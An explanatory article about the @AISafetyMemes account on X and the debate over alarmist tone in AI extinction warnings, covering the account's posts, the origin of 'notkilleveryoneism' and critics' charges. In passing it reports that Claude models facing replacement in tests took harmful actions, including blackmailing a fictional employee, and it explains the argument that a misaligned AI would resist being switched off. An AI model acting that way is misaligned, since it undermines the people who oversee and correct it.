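# The AISafetyMemes account and the dispute over alarmist tone in AI-risk messaging

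## What is the AISafetyMemes account, and what does it post?

@AISafetyMemes is an anonymous account on X (formerly Twitter). It uses memes, screenshots and short, emphatic comments on AI news to warn of human extinction from AI. Its display name is "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes". In September 2026 it had about 187,900 followers.

The account is part of a wider argument about alarmist tone, which here means wording or presentation that conveys more danger or certainty than the cited evidence supports. Some people who fear extinction from AI dislike that tone as much as people who think the fear is nonsense. People also disagree about whether particular posts are alarmist, which is hard to judge without knowing what the fear is.

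### The fear behind the account

The AI safety movement is a loose group of researchers, campaigners and donors who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Its members worry mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and about more capable systems that might follow. Engineers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, rather than by writing its behavior line by line. They cannot simply read off from those numbers what the finished system will pursue. Getting an AI to pursue what people intend is called the alignment problem.

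If training goes wrong, an AI system could end up with a goal its makers didn't intend. Almost whatever that goal is, the system has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve anything while it is off. Resistance from a weak system would be a nuisance, but a system that could outthink its makers might succeed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of this argument, added in his 2023 *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that people in other fields can fail, learn and try again, but that with superhuman AI "you do not get to learn from your mistakes, because you are dead."

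The argument has prominent opponents, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun. He holds that superintelligent machines would have no built-in drive to preserve themselves, and the rest of the argument depends on that drive. But the fear also has mainstream support. In May 2023 hundreds of experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of several large AI companies. The executives' signatures led some newspapers to suspect a public relations exercise. Criticism that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power is known as criti-hype.

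Existential risk includes extinction, which is the worst case, and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future that leaves some people alive.

### Why part of the movement turned to the public

For years the movement mostly addressed a small audience. Researchers wrote for one another, and campaigners courted people who ran AI companies, funded them or might one day regulate them. The movement also overlapped with the industry. Anthropic's founders pledged to be more safety-conscious than their rivals, and the company took early investment from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

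The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave up on that quiet approach in early 2024. It had spent most of its existence on technical research, but now it prioritized broad public communication and policy change. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI made the change because its staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to hold back frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) for a very long time.

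MIRI's new aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It observed that policymakers deal mostly in compromise, but it believed that nothing short of a shutdown would save humanity, so it saw little value in winning a modest concession in a private meeting. It set about enlarging its communications team to address officials and the public together. The *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* acknowledged that the institute's bluntness might get it "discounted or uninvited in the short term" but predicted that a reputation for straight talk would survive.

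This rested on a guess about how ordinary people would react. Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard of the extinction risk, they tended to reply that maybe nobody should build AGI, then. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* he wrote that the report gave him "a tiny flash of hope". This is thin evidence, because it is a secondhand remark about an unknown number of conversations. But it does explain why someone who had spent two decades on technical argument might come to think that the public needed to be told about the risk more than it needed to be convinced.

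Others were taking the same approach in other formats. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. By April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer was reporting on "doomer" influencers, online creators who spread the warning. "Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. @AISafetyMemes was already posting before MIRI changed its approach.

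### Where "notkilleveryoneism" comes from

The odd word in the account's display name comes from a dispute over labels. People who worried about extinction used to call their field "AI safety". The phrase then spread to self-driving cars that crash and image classifiers that make racist mistakes, and a newcomer could no longer tell which problem a "safety researcher" worked on. The meaning of "alignment" broadened too. In 2022, OpenAI applied the term to InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow users' instructions, which had no obvious connection to extinction. The essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", but who might have said the opposite five years earlier.

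Yudkowsky campaigned to replace "safety" with a term whose meaning could not be broadened. He complained that "safety" had come to mean short-term, fundable topics favored by the academic left, which most people would call AI ethics. The half-joking term "AI notkilleveryoneism" names one narrow aim, keeping AI from killing everyone. By Yudkowsky's standard, an AGI counts as "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He meant this very low standard to show how hard the problem is, since he thinks present techniques would not meet it.

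The first use of "notkilleveryoneism" is hard to identify. MIRI (2023) referred to a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem" in a post published on March 21, 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly digest of AI news, used the word in his third installment, *AI #3*, where he hoped he was past the worst of the "Bad NotKillEveryoneism Takes". Mowshowitz did not explain the word and MIRI added only "alignment" in parentheses, so both evidently expected readers to know it already, and it must be older than either text.

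The term never displaced "AI safety". Although it was meant to make the subject clearer, some people in the field avoid it as inaccurate, because they think a misaligned AI could seize control, or kill a great many people, without killing literally everyone. Their objection anticipates the complaint about alarmist tone, since they take the danger seriously but still think the wording overstates it.

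### The profile and the audience

The account was active by 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 brought AI risk into the news. Its profile gives no personal name. The self-description reads "Techno-optimist, but AGI is not like the other technologies", which accepts the common objection that people have predicted disaster from many inventions and usually been wrong, but treats AGI as an exception. The display name ends with a pause symbol, which on X signals support for halting the development of frontier AI.

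The profile also sets out a plan. The first step is to make memes, the second is a row of question marks, and the last is to lower p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who quote the same figure may have different catastrophes in mind. The term probably began in a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on the forum LessWrong, and it became common in 2023. The plan is a reference to a *South Park* episode in which gnomes steal underpants, have no second step, and expect a profit. MIRI's strategy suggests one possible second step, in which alarmed members of the public press governments to stop the companies. The joke is that any part of this plan could fail.

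The account's followers include people whose work is the subject of its posts. They include Bengio; Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic; and Elon Musk, who owns X and has his own AI business. Following the account does not amount to endorsing it, since people also follow accounts to keep an eye on critics or to be amused, and they may not read a given post. The list does show that the account can reach people inside the industry as well as the general public.

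The account's images also appear outside X. The AI Safety Memes Wiki, an index compiled by Victor Li and other contributors, draws mostly on them and is hosted on AI Safety Info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers. Anyone can propose additions through a shared document. The rationale for the index is that a good meme makes a key point easy to remember and share.

The best-known image of the genre is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, holding up a smiley-face mask. The monster stands for a language model after its first, bulk training, and the mask stands for the agreeable manner that later training adds. The image quickly conveys that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about the system beneath, which would otherwise take a paragraph to explain. But it can also mislead, because the monster's ugliness implies that the system beneath is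 hostile and resembles a creature, and researchers dispute both.

### From news item to post

When the account comments on news, it instead starts from an event or a research finding, picks a quotation or a telling detail, and adds emphasis or a dramatic gloss. Readers can check the event or finding, but the selection already shapes the story because a few words stand for a whole announcement. The account then uses the gloss to tell readers how to feel about the news, and many of them will read only the post.

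In February 2026 the account wrote "RETIREMENT. INTERVIEWS." in response to Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 3, a language model released in 2024 that the company had just retired. "Retirement interviews" is Anthropic's own term. Before the company withdraws a model, it asks the model about its development and deployment and records any preferences it expresses about future models, without promising to act on them. Opus 3 expressed interest in continuing to share its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company also kept the model available to paying users.

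The words are accurate, but the capitals and full stops emphasize each one and present the interviews as a sign that something very strange is going on at an AI company. Anthropic's reasons were more tentative. It said it did not know whether its models have moral status, and it wanted to take easy precautions in case they do. It also had a safety motive. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement, and a gentler retirement might give a model less cause to resist. These reasons make the practice less bizarre, though still unusual. Because the capitals add no factual claim and mention no danger, it would be hard to show that they overstate one.

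The account also praised Anthropic for its stand in a dispute with the Pentagon that same month. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic held out for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the government moved to cut it off from federal work. The account therefore posts more than predictions of doom. It will credit an AI developer for accepting a limit to its own detriment, even one that is building the technology the account fears.

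OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as that dispute came to a head, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned in March 2026. The account wrote that she had quit over "surveillance and Skynet". Kalinowski had said publicly that AI has an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they had received. She objected chiefly to the governance, saying that OpenAI had rushed out its announcement before defining the guardrails. She also said she respected her colleagues and Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

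Half of the account's phrase is a fair summary, since Kalinowski did resign and surveillance was one of her two named concerns. "Skynet" stands in for the other, weapons that fire without human authorization. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet is an American military network that receives control of the country's weapons, becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. The allusion fits her concern about autonomous weapons, which is where that story begins, but it also implies an AI rebellion, which her statement did not predict. She was objecting to what people might permit a machine to do. The phrase also omits her support for military uses of AI and presents her complaint about haste and missing rules as a flight from killer robots.

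Of the two posts, this one comes closer to alarmist tone as defined above, because a reader who saw only the post would attribute to Kalinowski a fear she had not expressed. A defender could answer that nobody takes a film reference for a quotation. Even if that is true, the post's calibration is hard to judge. Calibration is the match between how confidently someone makes claims and how often those claims prove true, and "Skynet" is not a claim that could prove false, nor does it indicate a degree of confidence.

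## Why do some people who share its fears object to the tone, and what is the reply?

Named members of the AI safety movement have said very little in public about @AISafetyMemes itself. The nearest thing to an endorsement is the AI Safety Memes Wiki's reliance on the account's images. But using those images doesn't amount to defending the account's commentary on the news, and when plex announced that AI Safety Info had adopted the index, the praise was only for what memes in general can do "at their best". Even fewer named members of the movement have publicly criticized the account.

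The movement's members have argued at length about style, in disputes over a protest at Meta and over the memes of another advocate, Kat Woods. Neither dispute was about @AISafetyMemes, and both are relevant to it only where its posts share the trait being criticized.

### Loose words and calibration

In September 2023 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to a demonstration outside Meta's San Francisco office. The forum's readers try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone could download a model and remove its safeguards. Elmore (2023) called Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe" in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*.

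Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that the Llama models of the day were far less dangerous than the systems most AI safety people feared, and that he expected their direct effects to be good on balance. He advised Elmore to protest against the policy of releasing weights because of what future models might do. Elmore answered that current models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that future models were unsafe because of what they could do themselves.

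Ngo thought this made matters worse. He replied that using "unsafe" so broadly "generally makes the AI safety community look like miscalibrated alarmists". He called it a motte and bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He also feared that in five or ten years every proposal to reduce existential risk would carry the "baggage" of earlier claims about harm that had turned out false.

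Nobody can judge whether Elmore's sentence was well calibrated until the meaning of "unsafe" is fixed. The sentence was true if "unsafe" meant that users can remove the models' safeguards, but false if it meant that the models threatened catastrophe. Ngo's point was that the public might hear the second meaning and remember it.

Simeon, who posted as simeon_c, replied on the day of the protest. He agreed that calibration is better when nothing is lost by it, but thought that here it would make the message less likely to spread. "There's never been any epistemically calibrated social movement", he wrote, so holding this one to that standard would make it less likely to succeed. Even Henry Spira, an animal campaigner whom Simeon considered very thoughtful in person, used unnuanced messages to get results. Simeon thought climate activism had left whole sections of society with exaggerated beliefs,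 which he considered bad, but that it had probably succeeded partly because of them.

This may be right as history, but if every movement has been miscalibrated, then so were the ones that failed, and miscalibration can't explain why the others succeeded. Simeon offered his view of climate activism as a guess and asked whether anyone knew the research on radical flanks, meaning the effect that a movement's extreme wing has on its moderates. Nobody in the thread supplied any. He also added the condition that a moderate faction should exist alongside the activists and serious debate should continue in the background.

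Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, offered a more practical defense. He guessed that most people would never notice the difference between "this company's models are unsafe" and "this company's policy is unsafe". They would conclude that the company's AI work was bad, which is enough to create pressure. Precision becomes important later, when advocates meet with legislators or the company. But Johnston's defense of vague messages did not extend to the protest's complaint that Llama was not truly open source, which sounded like a demand for more openness from people who wanted less. He thought it would lead readers to the wrong conclusion, and Elmore eventually removed it as too confusing.

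Ngo's opening comment had 125 points, more than the announcement's 114 and Simeon's 4. But Simeon commented nine days after Ngo, when most readers had probably left the discussion, and the forum's users are hardly the public that a protest is meant to reach.

Another participant, Greg Colbourn, compared the two camps to climate scientists and climate protesters, and noted that the protesters had not discredited the scientists. That comparison holds only if the public can tell the groups apart. Climate scientists have universities, journals and an intergovernmental panel behind them. AI safety researchers and campaigners are harder to tell apart because they share forums and a vocabulary, and an anonymous account that takes its display name from that vocabulary adds to the confusion.

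just_browsing, a user of LessWrong, had earlier described the general problem under the name "don't make us look bad". An activist who puts a controversial idea in its least flattering light wins attention, while the cost falls on everyone else with the same goal. Vegans who keep quiet about their diet for fear of seeming holier-than-thou are bearing such a cost. just_browsing did not conclude that extreme voices should fall silent, since a movement without any might make no progress.

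### Crying wolf

Ngo's fear of baggage is a form of the crying-wolf argument. In 2023, when scientists, company heads and politicians suddenly began taking extinction seriously, some people in the movement worried that their outreach had succeeded too soon. If AI capable of killing everyone was still more than ten years away, then by 2028 the public would have seen benefits and some harms from ordinary AI but nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Leaders who remembered the embarrassment would then be hardest to persuade just when the real danger arrived. The proposed remedy was to admit openly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would come, that it might well take more than a decade, and that preparations had to begin anyway.

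False alarms make a source's warnings less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives a certain kind of danger a 5% chance of being real, so that 50 of 1,000 such cases are dangerous and 950 are harmless. A careful source raises the alarm in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones, which makes 45 true alarms and 95 false ones. A listener who hears one of these alarms should put the chance of danger at 45 in 140, or about 32%. A careless source catches the same 45 dangerous cases but also raises the alarm in 60% of the harmless ones, which makes 570 false alarms. Its alarm should raise the listener's estimate only from 5% to 45 in 615, or about 7%.

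Catching more of the dangerous cases would hardly help the careless source. Even if it caught all 50, its alarm would raise the listener's estimate of the danger only from 5% to about 8%, because the false alarms far outnumber the true ones. On this model a careless alarm is nearly worthless, but it never leaves anyone less worried than before. The damage that Ngo feared occurs only if the listener treats the whole movement as one source, and so gives a careful researcher's warning 7% when it deserves 32%.

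It is unclear how many false alarms the movement has actually raised. At a *New York Times* DealBook roundtable in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". People who make this charge seldom cite a prediction that failed. The best-known warnings of 2023 gave no date for a catastrophe. They include the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the one-sentence extinction statement and Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. Geoffrey Hinton did estimate in 2023 that AI would become smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, but that range runs to 2043.

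One advocate who thought the charge weak asked on Twitter for a single specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none. This is modest evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the advocate's followers were on the same side. The request did turn up some real embarrassments. One was a 2023 report by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, which classed models trained with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations as ones that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta's Llama 2 had already passed that mark and was free to download. The report was proposing rules, and setting a threshold for a rule is not the same as predicting disaster above it, just as setting a speed limit is not predicting a crash. But people who hear a model described as a possible existential risk, and then see it cause no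 catastrophe, will probably count that as a false alarm.

The crying-wolf argument is also limited, whatever the speaker's record, because a warning of a 10% risk is not refuted when the event fails to happen. The warning itself implied a 90% chance that it wouldn't. A listener who starts out evenly split between a 10% risk and no risk should still give the 10% estimate about a 47% chance of being right if nothing happens. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. If AI hasn't killed everyone by 2036, that will be very weak evidence that he was wrong.

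Repetition changes this, because if someone issued 30 separate warnings of a 10% risk and was right about the odds each time, the chance that all 30 would pass without incident is only about 4%. A long run without incident would then count heavily against the source. The posts of an account like @AISafetyMemes would have a poor record by now if each were a separate prediction. If they are instead one continuing warning about systems that do not exist yet, that warning has hardly been tested, and repeating it adds no evidence for it.

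That second reading is hard to prove wrong. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster, which protects him from failed predictions but exposes him to the complaint that his warning can be put off forever. An uneventful outcome doesn't always show that a warning was mistaken, either. The year 2000 arrived without the computer failures many people had feared, largely because programmers had spent more than a decade repairing the fault, but the public remembers the warning as a panic.

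Early signs suggest that the alarms of 2023 did not wear the audience out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could end humanity, and Fortune judged that his might be the first such message to truly break into the mainstream. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. But if Fortune is right, the earlier warnings, memes included, had not reached most people, who therefore had little chance to tire of them.

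### What a meme leaves out

An unintended goal is harder to draw than a monster, so people who see the movement's argument only in pictures may conclude that "AI is evil". That belief is fragile because an evening with a helpful chatbot seems to disprove it. It also suggests the wrong remedy, which is to make chatbots more polite.

Not every image degrades like this. Admirers of the shoggoth, the masked monster that the Twitter user Tetraspace first drew, say its central idea has survived thousands of remixes. Elon Musk's case makes that less certain. He shared the image in early 2023, and soon afterwards news broke that he was recruiting a team to build a less "woke" rival to OpenAI's chatbot. Outsiders can't know how he interpreted the image, but a viewer who thinks the mask is political politeness will want to remove it, which is not what the people who spread the image were asking for.

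The most detailed dispute over memes within the movement concerns Kat Woods, who posts them widely on Reddit. *Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods*, a post by just_browsing, criticized her content, its mood and her conduct. just_browsing typically agreed with the facts behind the memes and considered AI safety a pressing issue, but objected to how the memes presented it, and said that funnier ones would have prompted a post praising her. One meme seemed to imply that every objection to AI risk is easy to debunk, and "therefore you would be stupid to not believe X-risk via AI". It conveyed none of the difficulty and uncertainty that many thoughtful people have found after studying the question at length. just_browsing feared that bad memes could lead people not to take AI safety seriously, leaving it like PETA, the animal rights group known for provocative stunts.

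Readers on LessWrong mostly disliked the post, which its author later admitted was partly venting. One replied that it applied LessWrong's rule of explaining rather than persuading to places that had never adopted it. The commenter argued that AI safety exists to stop people from deploying dangerous systems, and that making Reddit smarter is not its job. The reply added that feelings move people to act, that many of the memes did answer bad arguments, and that PETA seems to get results. It quoted a long list of PETA's victories, including animal welfare improvements that McDonald's agreed to after two years of negotiations and more than 400 demonstrations.

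The list came from PETA's own website and is little evidence about memes. Demonstrators and negotiators won that concession from one company with a brand to protect. just_browsing's evidence, a personal reaction and some commercials that had backfired, was no better. Woods's posts scored well on Reddit, but just_browsing thought this was partly because people who disliked them would have left. It would take experiments to find out whether such material persuades or repels people.

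Defenders of memes usually say that they are an entry point and that nobody mistakes a picture for the whole case. This is a good description of the AI Safety Memes Wiki, where a curious reader can go straight from the joke to the argument. On X, people often see an image without the argument, so the defense depends on how many of them look for more.

It also doesn't answer just_browsing's main complaint. An entry point can omit the reasoning, as a book's cover does, without misstating how certain the conclusion is. "This might kill us, and nobody knows how likely it is" would fit on a meme. It would probably get fewer shares than a meme that makes doubters look stupid. Simeon was willing to accept that kind of meme in exchange for more reach, but Ngo was not.

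Some members of the movement think the trade also harms the people who make it. They advise AI safety researchers to stay off Twitter entirely because they believe its quick approval makes regular users think the way tweets are written, in short, combative bursts without context. Others answer that a writer can think elsewhere and use Twitter only to publish the result. That suits someone who posts links to finished essays, but it is harder for an account that comments on AI news as it breaks.

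## Why do people who reject its fears attack the alarm, and what is the reply?

People who share the account's fears argue about whether its tone helps the warning. Critics who think the warning is false try to explain why it reaches so many people. They say that wealthy donors fund the alarm, or that it helps to sell AI. Some add that it provokes violence.

Hardly any of the people who reject these fears name @AISafetyMemes. *The Meme That Eats the Argument* (2026), an unsigned four-minute episode of the podcast The Right Questions, cites the account as a sign of how common AI safety memes are on X. It asks whether viral memes in general, by distorting the argument, do more lasting harm than reaching a smaller but better-informed audience would. The better-known critics target authors, filmmakers, campaign groups and company heads, and their criticisms may not apply to an anonymous meme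 account.

### Manufactured panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued for years that the alarm is a product. In her 2023 Techdirt article *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she accused Sam Altman of frightening people to advertise products OpenAI actually makes. She thought worse of Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris, who in her view had only the fear to sell, and called their trade "Panic-as-a-Business". She also blamed prestigious newspapers and magazines for spreading claims she would have expected from tabloids. In a later article she wrote that $1.6 billion from the effective altruism movement had built hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk, and she concluded that a few billionaires ran the movement from the top.

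Weiss-Blatt is most persuasive when she disputes particular claims. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) reviews a documentary in which Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, says that an Anthropic model learned on its own to blackmail a fictional employee. She objects that the researchers pressed the model hard and worked through hundreds of prompts before they got that result. Drew Spartz's YouTube video about the same experiment flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video drew 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The audience's response rewarded Spartz for choosing the more frightening word without anyone paying him to do so.

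David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, made the charge political in 2025 when he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex." Fortune (2025) reported that what Sacks called "propaganda money" came largely from effective altruists. But some of the organizations they support lobby for regulation, and others pay for technical research. Some of the movement's money does buy popular content. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content, and ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views.

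A message can spread because a donor paid for it and still be true. Sacks's argument also depends on the warnings having caused the public's dislike of AI, and the evidence for that is poor. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. A leader at an AI company, quoted by Willison (2026), attributed the dislike to a much older distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry. That leader was defending the practice of warning people, but polls on data centers also suggest other causes. In one from 2026, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity rates.

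Readers can't test this charge on @AISafetyMemes because the account is anonymous and they can't trace the money behind it. For the same reason, whoever runs the account can't convincingly deny the charge.

### Criti-hype

The criti-hype argument does not depend on claims about donors. It holds that a company warning that its product could end civilization is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investors. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) joked that an AI able to wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails". He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock offerings when the latest warnings spread.

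Many who make this charge suspect a deliberate strategy. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and plays down their ordinary harms. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes extinction as a story the AI industry itself has imposed. The usual reply is that the people giving the warnings mean them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help the labs, although he thought many were too cozy with them. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, declined to judge the predictions but presumed the researchers making them are sincere.

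Pointing to the speakers' sincerity only answers an accusation of lying. Serazio thinks a warning can be honest and still work as an advertisement, "intentional or not". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that some people at the labs believe what they say, but argues that a decade of doomer talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" after each warning. He offers no comparison to support this. The companies' products improved and gained paying customers over the same decade, which would have attracted investors anyway. It is also hard to see why investors would welcome a warning that ends, as Yudkowsky's does, with a demand to shut the industry down.

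Critics also argue that the alarm distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, complained that apocalyptic claims terrorize the public while people suffer from AI pollution, fake nude images and disinformation. Ball (2026) and Emily Bender's newsletter (2024) make the complaint bluntly in their titles, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* and *"AI safety" is AI hype*. However, The Right Questions cites research that found no such distraction.

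A critic can reject the hype about AI and still believe the danger is real. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, dismisses the companies' round-number estimates of extinction as self-promotion, but takes seriously the risk that rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack infrastructure. He fears that the public will stop believing anyone because it can't tell warnings of a real catastrophe from publicity for a stock offering.

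Criti-hype fits @AISafetyMemes badly as an accusation about motive, because the account has no known product to sell and its display name includes a symbol calling for a halt to the AI companies' main business. The account might still advertise for those companies by accident. Critics have already extended the charge to people outside the industry, as fromjason.xyz did with the YouTuber Hank Green, who had cited Anthropic and the 2023 extinction statement in a video.

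The account's "Skynet" post about Caitlin Kalinowski shows how such an accident could happen. Her actual complaint was that managers were rushing, and the idea of a machine powerful enough to rebel is more flattering to OpenAI's engineers. But the post kept the word "surveillance", so it did not drop present harms altogether.

### Incitement

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry insiders who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". According to the charging documents, the suspect was carrying a text that discussed humanity's "impending extinction" from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's bestseller.

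If the charging documents are accurate, fear of extinction was probably part of the motive, which makes Lehane's accusation harder to dismiss. But the documents don't establish that the book, or anyone's alarmist tone, led to the attack. A person already inclined to violence may go looking for a cause, and many people read the book without attacking anyone. The book could still have contributed, since an argument can push one unstable person toward violence without affecting thousands of others.

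Weiss-Blatt had worried about this for some time. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI, a small protest group in the Bay Area, was "creating the next Unabomber". In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat from one of the group's cofounders. According to Stop AI, he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. Earlier, when talking about blockades, he had said that he didn't care about a criminal record if everyone was going to be dead soon. That remark connects the belief in doom to lawbreaking but not to violence. Stop AI expelled him, told the police and warned the AI companies.

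The group went well beyond saying that AI is dangerous. It accused OpenAI of the "attempted murder of everyone", and another cofounder said of the company's staff, "These people want to see you dead." Such sentences give an angry reader someone to blame who can be found. The account accuses nobody of wanting anyone dead in its posts on Anthropic's retirement interviews and on Kalinowski, and it has praised Anthropic.

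If someone applied Lehane's charge to posts like those, it would have to rest on the bare message that AI may kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, says the same thing, and a rule that counted this as incitement would forbid people to state the fear at all, however calmly. Anger at executives also has other sources. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that online sympathy for people who attack CEOs extends well beyond those who worry about superintelligence.

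### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Others had said much the same before him, but to smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, while Coxon's thread had reached 173 million by late September. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI had become more salient to the public in one week than in the whole previous year. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

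Lichtenberg thought the timing mattered more than the argument, because majorities of Americans had turned against data centers earlier that year. He also pointed to what economist Timur Kuran and legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, regardless of the evidence. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 173 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

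The backlash began within days. On the right, Stauffer (2026), in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, noted that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations, and Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. On the left, Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, called them the "psyops" of a chatbot industry. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, blamed reporters for repeating the industry's doomsday talk. President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Some critics attacked Coxon himself. Marcus, who thinks Coxon's prediction is absurd, defended him against false claims about his work history and against a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

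Tyler Johnston, an AI safety advocate who works with The Midas Project, tried to find out who was behind the campaign. He had criticized the AI industry's lobbying on a NonZero podcast (2026) three months before Coxon resigned. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and claiming that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time, and each rose sharply after Coxon's resignation.

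Johnston concluded that an overlapping web of accounts had produced and amplified much of the campaign. The accounts included those of the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Innovation Council Action has Sacks's blessing and planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections. Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known industry ties, including Stewartson. He conceded that AI safety groups are well funded too and deserve skepticism, but argued that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much".

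His method can't show how much of the backlash the industry caused. He searched for accounts making the attacks, so his sample is weak evidence about everyone else who doubted Coxon. Keywords miss critics who use other words, and they can catch people who quote an attack in order to rebut it. A sudden rise is to be expected after a huge news story, even without coordination. The same search for words such as "extinction" and "pause" would probably have turned up a cluster of accounts with ties to the movement's donors. The study does show that people with money and power at stake were among the loudest critics, which is reason to doubt that the backlash was simply the public's response to alarmism.

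Coxon's thread is a useful test of how much tone matters because it was an insider's resignation statement, not a meme. It still drew a fierce backlash, and the attacks Johnston describes were mostly about allegiance and regulation. Milder wording would probably not have stopped critics from calling Coxon a partisan. But his message was not mild. He said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leike had made a more cautious complaint, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and it reached a far smaller audience. The two cases differ in too many ways to show whether opponents react to the wording, the claim or the size of the audience.

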